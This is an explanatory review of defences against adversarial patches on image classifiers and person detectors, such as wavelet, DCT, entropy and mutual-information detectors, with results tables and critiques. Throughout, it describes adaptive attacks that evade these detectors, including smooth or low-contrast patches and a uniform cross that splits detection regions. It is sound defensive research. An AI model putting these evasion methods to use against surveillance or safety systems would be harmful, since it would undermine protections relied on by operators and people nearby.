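A patch of one or two pixels leaves hardly any residual, so Arvinte and colleagues added a second rule. A classifier gives every class a raw score, called a logit, and chooses the class with the highest. The detector flags an image if its two highest logits differ by less than a margin κ, even if the residual looks normal. With κ = 3, it flags an image that scores 9.1 for "cat" and 7.0 for "dog", because the difference is only 2.1.

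They tested this with an attack that changes a single pixel. It fooled the classifier in 300 of 2,700 attempts, and only two of the 300 escaped detection at κ = 3. Without the margin rule, the residual network detected 60% of the 300, more than its designers had expected for a single-pixel change. The rule also flags clean images that the classifier labels with low confidence, so the number of false alarms depends on how confident the classifier usually is.

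### Tests on small photographs

The tests used the 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR-10 photographs and VGG-19, a classifier with 89.95% accuracy on clean images. The patches measured at most 8 × 8 pixels. In the first test, the attacker knew everything about the classifier but did not know a detector existed.

The table reports the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC), which is the probability that the detector gives a random attacked image a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing would score 50%. The last column gives the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of attacks. The margin rule was switched off.

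| Largest change per pixel | Attacks that fooled the classifier | ROC-AUC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 grey levels | 15.89% | 93.38% | 25.75% |
| 16 grey levels | 25.55% | 98.20% | 6.67% |
| 64 grey levels | 62.77% | 99.95% | 0.03% |
| No limit | 82.21% | 99.99% | 0.00% |

The detector works best on the strongest attacks, although its training set contained only weak ones. Faint patches are harder to find, but they also fool the classifier less often. An older method that uses only the classifier's confidence did worse on stronger attacks, with its ROC-AUC falling from 88.93% on the weakest attack to 46.38% on the strongest. An unrestricted patch makes the classifier confident in its wrong answer, so the method can't detect it by looking for low confidence.

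### Trying many positions

Those figures are averages for a patch at one random position. An attacker may be able to try the patch in other positions, for example by uploading many versions of a photograph to a face-tagging service from different accounts. Arvinte and colleagues simulated such an attacker, who still knew nothing about the detector and could not see its output. They counted an image as protected only if the detector caught the patch at every position.

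With κ = 3, the defense protected 8% of 200 test images. Raising κ to 8 protected about half of the images but increased the false positive rate to 17%.

A detector that catches each attempt with 99% probability will catch all of 250 independent attempts only 8% of the time. A high detection rate per image therefore does little to protect a service that allows unlimited uploads. Blocking an account at the first alarm would probably help the service more than a stricter margin, because it would leave the attacker with about a 1% chance of success per account.

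### When the attacker knows the detector

Arvinte and colleagues also gave the attacker the detector's weights, σ and κ. With no limit on pixel changes, the attacker fooled both classifier and detector in 32.05% of attempts. A comparable attack on the classifier alone succeeded in 46.3% of attempts, so the detector stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

The attacker succeeded on 87.8% of images when given 40 positions to choose from. If success at each position were independent, a 32% chance at each would have let the attacker succeed on practically every image. Some images must therefore be hard to attack wherever the patch goes. Even so, Arvinte and colleagues expect that searching all of the several hundred positions could raise the rate to 100%.

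The 32% may also understate what a well-informed attacker could do. Wavelet denoising has no usable derivative, so the attack used a form of BPDA that treats the residual as rising by 1 whenever a pixel rises by 1. But if the attacker brightens a smooth area evenly, the denoised copy brightens with it and the residual hardly changes. The approximation is therefore worst for the smooth changes that the detector cannot detect. Chiang and colleagues attacked LGS far more successfully once they used a more accurate derivative, and nobody appears to have tried the equivalent here.

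Arvinte and colleagues noticed that the patches that got through had visibly smoother textures and colour gradients than ordinary patches, and describe them as almost natural. The attack had no smoothness penalty, but the optimiser still arrived at smooth patches because those evaded the detector. LGS also misses smooth patches, so running both detectors would add little against this attacker. The researchers recommend combining their detector with a different kind of test.

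Keeping the detector secret did help. In another test, the attacker trained a substitute that agreed with the detector on 98% of the validation data, then built patches to evade the substitute. All of the patches fooled the real classifier, but only 15.22% also evaded the real detector.

### A block-wise test that uses depth

The residual detector classifies the image as a whole. *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing* (Feng, Jha and Prakash, 2022) describes a method that locates the patch and blacks it out before an object detector processes the image. The method uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG encoders also use to represent each 8 × 8 block of pixels as a sum of waves. The transform turns the 64 pixels into a table of 64 wave strengths, called coefficients. The waves get finer horizontally from left to right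 across the table and vertically from top to bottom, so the lower right quarter holds the 16 waves that are fine in both directions.

The program slides an 8 × 8 window over the image and adds up the sizes of those 16 coefficients at each position. Leaves or railings would also score highly, so the program sets the score to zero wherever the window contains an edge in a depth map, an image that records how far each point is from the camera. The outline of a real object usually coincides with a jump in distance, which a pattern printed on a flat surface lacks. An ordinary poster has no depth edges either, so the depth map can't be used to distinguish it from a patch.

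After a median filter removes isolated high scores, the program finds the largest remaining connected region. It blacks out the region's bounding rectangle only if the region covers at least 3,000 pixels, fills at least 70% of the rectangle and has an average score of at least 300. The program therefore removes at most one patch per image and assumes that the patch is roughly rectangular.

This choice of coefficients misses some high-frequency patches. A patch of vertical stripes does not vary from top to bottom, so all its waves lie in the top row of the table. The score leaves out that row, so the patch scores zero even if its stripes are black and white and one pixel wide.

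Feng and colleagues tested the method on street scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator that supplies exact depth maps. They measured mean average precision, which is the average precision described earlier, averaged over the kinds of object. The undefended detector scored 44.67% on clean images and 19.33% under attack, mostly because the patch made it draw boxes around objects that did not exist. On clean images, the DCT test did not lower the score and altered only 46 pixels per image. When the attacker did not account for the test, it raised the score under attack to 33.67%.

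An adaptive attacker then left a cross of uniform colour, eight pixels wide, through the middle of the patch. A window fits inside the arms of the cross and scores zero there, which can split one large suspicious region into four smaller ones. The defended model scored 31.33% when the cross was white. Letting the optimiser choose the colour as well lowered this to 18.33%, slightly below the result with no defence, so the colour evidently contributed to the attack.

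The full system also removes strongly saturated areas with many hues and replaces colours that are rare in the training images. With all three tests active, the lowest score was 38.00%, so most of the protection against an adaptive attacker came from the colour tests. The attacks ran for only 100 steps, and Feng and colleagues say better attacks may exist.

### Spectral decomposition at several scales

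*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), which searches for patches at several scales and blurs what it finds. ASD protects person detectors against patches that hide people and against adversarial clothing, whose pattern covers the whole garment.

ASD converts the image to grey, with values from 0 to 1, and applies the Haar wavelet to 2 × 2 blocks. For a block with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, it computes

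horizontal detail = ½(b + d − a − c)
vertical detail = ½(c + d − a − b)
diagonal detail = ½(a + d − b − c)
coarse value = ½(a + b + c + d)

The strength of the block is the square root of the sum of the three squared details. ASD then treats the coarse values as a new image, half the width and height, and repeats the process. By default it uses three levels, so the last level compares areas 4 pixels wide.

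At each level, ASD averages the strengths over 3 × 3 neighbouring blocks and marks where the average exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 0.17 at the first level and doubles at each subsequent level, because the coarse value is twice the average of its four pixels. ASD then enlarges the marked areas to the original image size, combines those from all levels, and applies a Gaussian blur to the combined area.

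When a straight vertical boundary runs through a block, the block's strength equals the brightness difference across it, so 0.17 corresponds to about 43 grey levels out of 255. A single boundary crosses only three of the nine blocks in the average, so it must have a difference of about 130 grey levels to exceed the threshold. The black-and-white checkerboard has a strength of 1 in every block. With the doubling divided out, the 8 × 8 ramp has strengths of about 0.03, 0.06 and 0.13 at the three levels, all below the threshold. A larger ramp with the same slope would reach 0.25 at a fourth level. Using several levels can therefore detect patterns that change too gradually for LGS, provided the patterns cover enough of the image.

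Using too many levels makes ASD blur the outlines of people, so it runs the object detector four times, on the original image and on versions cleaned with one, two and three levels. It then merges all the boxes and removes duplicates. Merging works well against a patch that hides a person, since one successful run is enough to find the person. It would work badly against a patch that creates false boxes, because any false box found in the original image would stay in the results unless a stronger box overlapped it.

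### Results for ASD

Zhang and colleagues combine ASD with adversarial training of the object detector on images with faint perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel. The table gives average precision for Faster R-CNN, a common object detector, under four attacks. AdvPatch is the patch from *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, and AdvTshirt is a similar patch for cloth that deforms. AdvTexture covers clothing with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT uses a four-colour camouflage pattern. The attacker knew the defence in every case.

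| Attack | No defence | ASD alone | Adversarial training alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 36.99 | 58.78 | 55.46 | 88.00 |
| AdvTshirt | 8.93 | 60.16 | 9.59 | 62.04 |
| AdvTexture | 0.21 | 15.86 | 29.08 | 70.08 |
| AdvCaT | 0.32 | 4.71 | 39.59 | 54.64 |

ASD provides nearly all the protection against AdvTshirt, but does very little by itself against the camouflage because the four muted colours keep the strengths low. The combination scored 96.12 on clean photographs, about the same as the undefended detector.

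The combination averaged 68.69 over the four attacks. NAPGuard, a network trained to find patches, was next best at 46.96 with the same adversarially trained detector. The lead was much smaller on another object detector, YOLOv8, where ASD with adversarial training averaged 57.81, 4.67 points more than LGS with adversarial training (53.14). LGS was seven points better on the camouflage. The 10.15-point lead that Zhang and colleagues report for YOLOv8 is over adversarial training alone.

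They also tried replacing the wavelets with a Fourier transform or a DCT of the whole image. Average precision against AdvPatch fell to about 55.5, the same as with adversarial training alone. These transforms measure which frequencies an image contains but not where, so they cannot show where to blur. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the DCT to one small window at a time.

The full version of ASD takes 56.8 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card, compared with 22.5 for the object detector alone. A single-run version takes 23.3 milliseconds and scored 78.91 against AdvPatch, so a system with a tight time limit could still get most of the benefit.

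In a test on videos of people wearing printed adversarial clothes, the combination of ASD and adversarial training scored 100 on both AdvTexture and AdvCaT. The test is less informative than those scores suggest, because adversarial training alone scored 99.01 and 100, and the clothes were designed against undefended detectors. ASD alone scored 85.94 on AdvTexture and 18.95 on AdvCaT.

### Three attacks on ASD

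Zhang and colleagues built three adaptive attacks and ran them in the AdvPatch setting. In the first, the attacker computes the model gradient through both the blurring step and the object detector. In the second, the attacker also adds the squared detail values to the loss to penalise patches that ASD could find. In the third, the attacker restricts every patch pixel to values between 0.415 and 0.585, a band of greys 0.17 wide.

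Without adversarial training, average precision was 71.68, 71.85 and 58.78 respectively. The narrow band worked best because a patch that stays inside it cannot exceed the threshold at any level, except perhaps along its border. Adversarial training raised the scores to 90.04, 88.00 and 92.71, and made the low-contrast patches the least effective.

The researchers justify this with a proof that if no pixel changes by more than ε, the strength at level i changes by at most 2^i × ε. They conclude that a patch with weak detail must also be a small change to the pixels, which is the kind of change that adversarial training covers. This doesn't follow, because the proof only limits how much a small pixel change can alter the strength, and a large pixel change can also have weak detail. A flat black square on a white shirt changes every pixel under it by the maximum amount and has no detail in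 its interior. A grey patch from the third attack changes a black coat by at least 0.415, 13 times the 8/255 used in training.

The high scores are therefore an experimental result, and a different attack could still succeed. The obvious candidate is a patch whose brightness varies gradually over the full range from black to white. The second attack, which was the most effective against the combined defence, could in principle produce such a patch, but Zhang and colleagues report only one weight for its penalty.

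Studies also disagree about whether excess detail is a reliable sign of a patch. Zhang and colleagues found that AdvPatch and AdvTexture had much stronger detail than ordinary image regions at each of the five finest levels, but they compared them with only 16 random regions from photographs, which may have included few busy textures. Zheng and colleagues compared the frequency content of five kinds of patch, two of them naturalistic (constrained to look like ordinary pictures). They found little difference in high-frequency content between the naturalistic patches and the others, and the patches' high-frequency content was hard to distinguish from the background's. Most of the defences they tested still did much worse on the naturalistic patches, so they looked for the cause in the overall distribution of the images instead of in their fine detail. ASD with adversarial training scored at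 least 89.62 on a set of ready-made naturalistic patches, but nobody had optimised those patches against it.

### Resolution, compression and distance

These detectors measure detail in pixels, so anything that changes how many pixels a pattern covers also changes the measurement. A checkerboard with squares 4 pixels wide shows up at ASD's third level. If the person wearing it halves their distance from the camera, the squares become 8 pixels wide. Where the squares line up with ASD's blocks, only a fourth level would respond. They rarely line up exactly, so some boundaries would still register at finer levels. If the person walks away, the pattern moves to the second level, then the first, and finally blends into grey.

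Distance weakens the attack as well. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches with a phone, and the undefended object detector's average precision rose from about 60% to 85% as the distance grew to 9 metres. A patch that is too far away to find may also be unable to fool the object detector. A tester needs to check this for each camera, though, because the object detector and the patch detector may fail at different distances.

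Resizing has the same effect as distance and is easier to overlook. Zhang and colleagues scaled all their images to 416 × 416 pixels. If a system shrinks a frame from 1,664 pixels wide to 416, each new pixel averages a 4 × 4 area, and the detail in the frame's first two levels is lost before ASD starts. Running the patch detector on the full frame would preserve that detail but take longer. The residual network was trained on 32 × 32 images, so it would need retraining for a camera of any ordinary resolution.

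JPEG compression can also bring a window's total below the limit of 300 that Feng and colleagues set. Sixteen high-frequency coefficients of strength 20 add up to 320, but the total falls to zero if the encoder rounds each of them to zero. A high-contrast patch would probably still stand out, but a limit chosen on uncompressed simulator images won't suit a compressed video stream. The DCT test also needs a depth map aligned with the photograph, and a real stereo camera or laser scanner produces a less accurate map than a simulator does.

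Poor light adds random noise to every part of the picture. Arvinte and colleagues trained their network to accept noise of up to 3 grey levels, and the noise from a camera at night can exceed that. In phone tests by Zheng and colleagues, various defences worked better as the light got brighter.

A detector can depend less on the finest detail by blurring the image before searching it. Wang, Ni and colleagues do this in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* because cameras already weaken the fine contrast of many natural textures, while patches can keep abrupt blocks of colour after blurring. This search would miss a one-pixel checkerboard, which blurs to plain grey, so it helps that they combine the search with a second map based on edges.

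## Finding patches by local entropy and mismatch with their surroundings

A patch can contain many different pixel values yet change too gradually for a gradient detector to detect, as the 8 × 8 ramp showed. *Jedi* (Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues, 2023) looks for that variety by measuring local entropy. Other detectors compare each region with the rest of the image, on the assumption that something pasted in or stuck on will not match.

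### Entropy in a window

The entropy of a window is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the proportion of pixels at each value. An ordinary greyscale image has 256 levels, so H cannot exceed 8 bits, however large the window is.

Camera noise gives even a blank wall some entropy in a photograph. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 grey levels, the wall's entropy is about 3.6 bits, and at 10 grey levels it is about 5.4 bits. A sensible threshold therefore has to come from clean images taken under similar conditions.

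Tarchoun and colleagues cut 50 × 50 pixel squares from ordinary photographs and from patches. The mean entropy of the patches was at least about 30% higher, although the two ranges overlapped slightly. They also tracked a patch while Brown's method optimised it. The patch started as a uniform image, and its entropy soon passed the average for natural images and came close to that of random noise. This result comes from one unconstrained optimiser, so it doesn't show that a patch needs high entropy to work.

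### How Jedi removes a patch

Jedi slides a window over the image and records the entropy at each position. It keeps only the positions where the entropy exceeds

threshold = μ + (w₁ + w₂)σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of local entropy in clean images. The defender chooses w₁ according to how much risk is acceptable, and Jedi adjusts w₂ to the current image. Suppose clean windows average 5 bits with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the weights add up to 1, the threshold is 5.8 bits. If a busier scene raises their sum to 1.5, the threshold becomes 6.2 bits, and Jedi misses a 6-bit patch that it would have caught at the lower threshold.

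The positions that remain rarely match the outline of the patch, because parts of the patch fall below the threshold and edges elsewhere rise above it. Jedi deletes small scattered groups, which mostly come from edges, and passes the rest to an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to rebuild complete data from incomplete data. Jedi's autoencoder has a single hidden layer of 100 neurons and turns the broken map into a solid mask. Tarchoun and colleagues trained it on masks with the positions, sizes and shapes they considered likely for a patch, so the mask could be wrong for a patch with an unexpected shape. In *PAD*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) list this dependence on training data as a practical weakness of entropy-based methods.

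Finally, Jedi fills the masked area by inpainting. It starts at the boundary and works inwards, replacing each pixel with a weighted sum of nearby pixels from outside the mask. The filling only has to stop the patch from working, so it doesn't need to match the hidden scene.

### Jedi's detection and recovery figures

Tarchoun and colleagues count a patch as detected when the mask and the true patch have an intersection over union (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) above 0.5. This is stricter than only flagging that an image contains a patch, because a mask in the wrong place doesn't count as a detection. The table gives the percentage of patches detected.

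| Images and attack | Jedi | LGS | Jujutsu |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, LaVAN | 87.20 | 44.50 | 10.85 |
| Pascal VOC 2007, Brown's patch | 90.71 | 34.30 | 19.22 |
| CASIA, hiding patch | 93.49 | 57.25 | not applicable |
| INRIA, naturalistic hiding patch | 38.80 | 73.11 | not applicable |

CASIA contains pictures of people indoors under controlled conditions, and INRIA contains pictures of people outdoors. Tarchoun and colleagues say that Jedi detects 90% of patches on average. That is the average for the other three rows, but including INRIA lowers it to about 78%.

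A separate test measured recovery, using Brown's patch on ImageNet and Pascal VOC and the hiding patch from *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* on CASIA and INRIA. The figures are accuracy for ImageNet and Pascal VOC, and average precision for CASIA and INRIA. The last column is the share of the lost score that Jedi restored.

| Images | No patch, no defence | Patch, no defence | Patch, Jedi | Loss restored |
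|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.10 | 39.26 | 64.34 | 72% |
| Pascal VOC 2007 | 72.17 | 26.94 | 66.40 | 87% |
| CASIA | 91.47 | 39.60 | 88.21 | 94% |
| INRIA | 53.22 | 12.17 | 28.03 | 39% |

On ImageNet, Jedi corrected 67% of the predictions that the patch had changed and spoiled 2.77% of those that had been right despite the patch. The gap between CASIA and INRIA probably has a lot to do with background, since Tarchoun and colleagues chose INRIA as an uncontrolled outdoor setting with high entropy. But the two datasets differ in other ways, and the object detector was much less accurate on INRIA to begin with.

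### Do naturalistic patches have high entropy?

Tarchoun and colleagues report that naturalistic patches can usually be detected by their entropy, even though they look like ordinary pictures. Jedi's recovery rate against naturalistic patches reached 76%, while LGS did much worse on them than on ordinary patches. They conclude that patches may inherently need high entropy even when they look natural.

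Their own detection figures make this less convincing. On INRIA, Jedi located only 38.80% of the naturalistic patches, while LGS located 73.11%. Covering part of a patch can be enough to disable it, which may be how Jedi recovered predictions without meeting the 0.5 standard. Jing and colleagues also tested Jedi on six naturalistic patches with the object detector Faster R-CNN. They checked only whether the mask covered at least half of each patch, which it did for 27% to 36% of them.

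### The low-entropy test

Tarchoun and colleagues then tried to build a patch that Jedi would miss. Entropy depends on counts of pixel values, so it provides no useful gradient for optimising the patch. They therefore alternated between running an ordinary attack for a number of steps and reducing the patch's entropy if it was over the limit. To reduce it, they tried replacing various colours with the most similar other colour in the patch, kept the version that fooled the model most often, and repeated this until the entropy was low enough.

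On Pascal VOC, the patches made with entropy limits of 7 and 5 partly evaded Jedi. But the attack's success rate fell from 64% without a limit to 8% for the low-entropy patch, so an attacker would gain little by evading detection this way.

The result is encouraging for Jedi, but it comes from one search method on one classification task. Merging randomly chosen colours is a crude way to look for a low-entropy patch, and each merge can undo the attack's latest progress. LGS also passed its designers' adaptive test, but failed when Chiang and colleagues used a better derivative. Tarchoun and colleagues say the link between entropy and effectiveness is empirical and needs further analysis.

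The tests by Zhang and colleagues include a partial counterexample. The AdvCaT clothing uses four colours, so the design has at most 2 bits of entropy, yet it reduced an undefended Faster R-CNN to an average precision of 0.32. A strong attack evidently doesn't need many colours, at least when it covers a whole garment, which has far more area than a patch. Jedi might still find the clothing in a photograph, because shading and noise raise the entropy. Four well-separated flat colours with noise of 3 grey levels can reach about 5.6 bits.

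### Jedi as an alarm

Jedi repairs images without raising an alarm. In *SpaNN*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) turned it into a detector, Jedi-detect, to compare with their own detector, which searches for clusters of strong activity inside the model. Jedi-detect runs the model on the original and masked images and raises an alarm if the outputs differ.

The test used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would score 50%. The attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 were image-specific, while those on INRIA and Pascal VOC used a ready-made, naturalistic patch meant to hide objects from the detector. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions. Its last column covers attacks that didn't change the model's output enough to count as successful.

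| Images | One patch | Two patches | Four patches | One patch, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.07 | 82.98 | 80.01 | 49.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.20 | 81.00 | 61.95 | 50.30 |
| INRIA | 68.94 | 62.30 | not tested | 50.90 |
| Pascal VOC 2007 | 65.15 | 62.26 | not tested | 53.12 |

With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, doubling the accuracy and subtracting 100 gives the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate. On ImageNet that gap is 78 percentage points for one patch, which is large enough to be useful. On INRIA it is only 38 points, so if Jedi-detect raised no false alarms, it missed more than 60% of the successful attacks.

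Jedi-detect performs near chance on failed attacks because it flags an image when removing the patch changes the output. If the patch didn't change the output, removing it usually won't either. This may not matter to a defender who only wants correct predictions, but one who wants to know when somebody is trying out patches needs a different detection method.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues also argue that any single entropy threshold is fragile. They made versions of 3,334 ImageNet pictures with one, two and four patches, then counted the windows in each image whose entropy exceeded a given fraction of the image's highest. How well the count separated clean from attacked images depended on the fraction. An attacker who knows the fraction can try to keep the count normal at that threshold.

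In a further test, hiding patches optimised to evade SpaNN also lowered Jedi-detect's detection rate, by more than expected from the Jedi paper's adaptive tests. This is weaker evidence against entropy-based detection than it appears, because some of the drop could have come from attacks that no longer worked. The patches became less effective as they became stealthier, and Jedi-detect misses ineffective patches by design.

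### How PAD looks for a mismatch

Jing and colleagues assume that a patch's content is unrelated to the scene around it (semantic independence) and that its image quality differs from that of its surroundings because it has a different origin (spatial heterogeneity). Their patch-agnostic defence (PAD) makes a map for each property and combines the two. It requires no training on patches.

To measure independence, PAD compares each window with its neighbours above, below, left and right by computing their mutual information:

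I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

p(a) is the proportion of pixels in the first window with value a, p(b) is the proportion in the second window with value b, and p(a, b) is the proportion of pixel pairs with values a and b, respectively. A program would normally pair the pixels at matching positions. The result is the number of bits by which knowing the value of a pixel in one window reduces the uncertainty about its partner.

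For example, if windows A and B both contain the pixels 0, 0, 1, 1, each pixel in A determines the corresponding pixel in B, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If B contains 0, 1, 0, 1 instead, each value in A is paired equally often with 0 and 1, so knowing A doesn't help predict B. The mutual information is then 0, although B still has 1 bit of entropy.

To measure image quality, PAD saves the image again as a JPEG at several quality settings and records how much each pixel changes. JPEG rounds the strength of each wave in the image to a multiple of a constant that depends on the quality setting, so a region changes little when it is saved again with the same constant. Suppose the background was saved with a constant of 50, and one of its waves has a strength of 400. Saving the image again with 50 leaves that wave at 400 but moves a wave of strength 430 in a freshly pasted patch to 450.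 Saving it with 60 instead would move the background wave to 420. Regions with different compression histories therefore change least at different settings. Image forensics has long used this effect to find pasted areas in photographs.

PAD rescales both maps to the same range and averages them. It keeps only the highest fifth of the values in each image, then removes small isolated spots and fills gaps. It gets exact outlines from the Segment Anything Model, a general program that divides an image into regions. PAD blacks out every region that lies at least half inside the remaining suspicious area.

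Because the threshold is relative, some pixels pass it even in a clean image. PAD relies on these pixels being scattered enough for the clean-up step to remove them. The threshold also limits how much patch area PAD can mark directly, since no more than about a fifth of the image can pass the threshold.

### PAD's results

Jing and colleagues tested PAD on the 288 test photographs in INRIA. They also ran LGS and Jedi, and retuned Jedi for some patches because its default settings worked less well. The table averages their results, measured as average precision, over three printable hiding patches and six naturalistic ones.

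| Object detector | Patches | No defence | LGS | Jedi | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Printable | 55.9 | 78.3 | 63.0 | 87.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | Naturalistic | 65.2 | 70.4 | 67.5 | 83.5 |
| YOLOv3 | Printable | 61.9 | 76.2 | 60.9 | 88.5 |
| YOLOv3 | Naturalistic | 61.5 | 71.2 | 66.7 | 86.0 |
| YOLOv5s | Printable | 38.4 | 48.9 | 46.2 | 84.1 |
| YOLOv5s | Naturalistic | 34.8 | 43.2 | 50.0 | 62.9 |

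PAD came first in every row and barely changed average precision on clean photographs. Precision fell by 0.02 points on Faster R-CNN and 0.34 on YOLOv3, and rose by 0.45 on YOLOv5s. Jedi did little for YOLOv3, and was slightly worse than no defence against the printable patches. Jing and colleagues attribute this to high-entropy areas in the background. They developed PAD and may not have tuned Jedi to perform at its best, but Jedi also performed poorly on INRIA in its own designers' tests.

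PAD also located more patches. On Faster R-CNN, it covered at least half of the patch in 65% to 86% of cases for the printable patches and 31% to 81% for the naturalistic ones. Jedi did so in 29% to 35% and 27% to 36% of cases, respectively. This measure doesn't penalise a mask for covering areas outside the patch, so it is only informative alongside the average precision.

One comparison shows why a tester should check whether a defense locates the patch, as well as measuring the detector's accuracy. Against a 75-pixel DPatch, Jedi covered at least half of the patch only 9% of the time, yet average precision rose from 52.5 to 94.2, so something other than accurate removal must have weakened the attack. Jing and colleagues attribute Jedi's apparent success in another test to the resizing that its autoencoder requires.

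For printed patches, they used APRICOT, a collection of 1,011 photographs of patches that make an object detector report objects that aren't there. PAD lowered the attack success rate to 2.27%, only 0.1 points worse than a segmentation network trained on APRICOT itself. They also filmed nine printed hiding patches in five places and chose 1,100 frames in which the attacks tended to work. PAD did better than Jedi and the segmentation network on these frames.

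Jing and colleagues found the recompression map generally more useful against digital attacks and the mutual information map more useful against physical ones. A patch pasted into a file usually has a different compression history from the background, whereas a camera captures and compresses a printed patch together with its surroundings. In the digital tests on YOLOv8n, for example, recompression alone scored 86.3 against one printable patch, compared with 78.6 for mutual information alone.

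The main experiments do not test patches optimised against PAD. An attacker optimising such a patch could avoid the recompression trace by printing it, and could try to change the mutual information by repeating a pattern inside it. Mutual information between adjacent windows also depends on their position. In the middle of a large patch, a window's four neighbours are also in the patch, so comparing them cannot show that the patch is foreign to the scene.

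### ODDR and PatchBlock

Anomaly detectors from 2025 and 2026 split the image into pieces, describe each piece with some statistic and treat the most unusual pieces as the patch. One example is ODDR (outlier detection and dimension reduction), which Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues presented at ICCV 2025. According to *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), ODDR marks a segment as an outlier when its features deviate statistically from the natural distribution, then smooths the segment by replacing it with a simplified version. In the ImageNet comparison in *STRAP-ViT*, a vision transformer attacked with a 40 × 40 pixel version of Brown's patch scored 74.3% with ODDR and 70.6% with either Jedi or LGS. The attacker did not adapt the patch to ODDR.

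*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) is a faster method for small devices such as cameras and robots. It runs on the CPU while the GPU runs the vision model. It cuts the image into overlapping 50-pixel squares and measures the mutual information between each square and its immediate neighbours.

An isolation forest then scores the squares. This algorithm builds many trees that repeatedly split the data in two, and an unusual item tends to end up alone after a few splits. If five squares have values of 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4 and 4.6, a single split between 2.4 and 4.6 isolates the last one. The standard algorithm splits at random, but PatchBlock chooses splits that separate the groups' averages widely relative to the spread inside each group, so it needs fewer splits. It treats about 1% of the squares as outliers and replaces each with an approximation that keeps 85% to 90%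 of its information.

On ImageNet images with Brown's patch, PatchBlock raised the score of the classifier ResNet-50 from 3.0% to 68.65%, compared with 79.45% without a patch. It raised a vision transformer's score from 0% to 77.9%. On INRIA, it raised the person-detection score from 14.28% to 92.86%. The INRIA percentages match 2 out of 14 and 13 out of 14, so that test may have been very small.

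In the published comparison of classification speed, PatchBlock took 0.317 seconds per image, against 0.431 for ODDR and 1.133 for Jedi. Searching a larger image for people took almost 1.4 seconds on the smallest device, which is too slow for a moving vehicle. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on clean images as minimal, but they do not report that accuracy with PatchBlock switched on. They assume an attacker who knows the defence, but they ran only standard attacks, none of which was optimised against PatchBlock.

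### High or low mutual information?

PAD and PatchBlock appear to contradict each other. In PAD, Jing and colleagues expect a patch to share unusually little information with its neighbours, while in PatchBlock, Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that squares containing a patch have unusually high mutual information. PAD's printed formulas also conflict with its stated expectation, because they use average mutual information as the suspicion score and keep the highest values, which would select the windows that share the most.

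How a program estimates mutual information may explain some of this. Two 50 × 50 windows of independent random grey levels have a true mutual information of zero. But the windows contain only 2,500 pixel pairs, spread over 65,536 possible combinations, so nearly every pair occurs just once, and each value seems to predict its partner. Simple counting gives an estimate of about 4.6 bits, compared with 0 for two perfectly flat windows. A noisy patch can therefore get a high score because it has high entropy, even if it is unrelated to its surroundings.

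If this happens in PatchBlock, the method is closer to Jedi than its description suggests, and a low-entropy patch might evade both. Grouping the grey levels into, say, 16 bands would reduce the error considerably. An isolation forest can flag unusually high or low values, so PatchBlock can work whether a patch raises or lowers the score. The direction matters in PAD, and anyone who implements it should check which way the score moves on a few patched images.

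### STRAP-ViT

STRAP-ViT works inside a vision transformer, a model that cuts the image into small squares and converts each into a list of numbers called a token. In the main tests by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, each token represents 16 × 16 pixels. STRAP-ViT converts the token into positive numbers p that add up to 1. It compares them with a reference q, the average for the same position in clean images, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

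JSD = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

The divergence is 0 if p and q are identical and reaches its maximum of 1 bit if they don't overlap at all. The score is the square root of the divergence. The paper describes setting a threshold from clean images to give a chosen false positive rate, but for simplicity the defence selects the K highest-scoring tokens, with K between 2 and 8. It then shrinks or flattens the numbers in those tokens with a random combination of three operations.

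The aim is to alter at least half of the patch. Two tokens cover 512 pixels, less than a third of a 40 × 40 patch. Altering half of that patch takes at least four tokens, and altering half of a 50 × 50 patch takes at least five. A defender therefore needs some idea of the largest likely patch when setting K, the number of tokens to alter. A larger K damages more of a clean image, because STRAP-ViT alters K tokens whether or not there is a patch.

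On ImageNet, the 40 × 40 version of Brown's patch lowered the transformer's accuracy from 80.5% to 3.6%, and STRAP-ViT restored it to 78.8%. Accuracy on clean images with the defence was 80.1%. These are the best figures among the three anomaly detectors, but the published tables contain errors. One accuracy is listed as 100.3%, and the results for two, three and four patches are identical to those for a single patch of another kind at three different sizes. The claim that STRAP-ViT can handle several patches needs support from a corrected table or an independent test.

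Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker. They optimised the patch to survive the random operations while keeping its divergence below the highest value among the tokens of a clean image. They report that this lowered accuracy by no more than 15% compared with clean images, which is still several times the loss from the ordinary attack. They give no table of results, number of steps or patch size, and a stronger attack could well do more damage.

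### Foliage, text, crowds and posters

Sunlit leaves and crowds can have as much entropy as a patch, because leaves range from nearly white to nearly black within a few centimetres and crowds combine many colours of skin, hair and clothing. Jedi removes scattered high-entropy spots, which helps with isolated branches and outlines but not with a hedge that fills a third of the picture, because the hedge forms one large area. Raising the threshold for busy scenes prevents some false alarms, but it also makes a patch in front of that hedge more likely to be missed.

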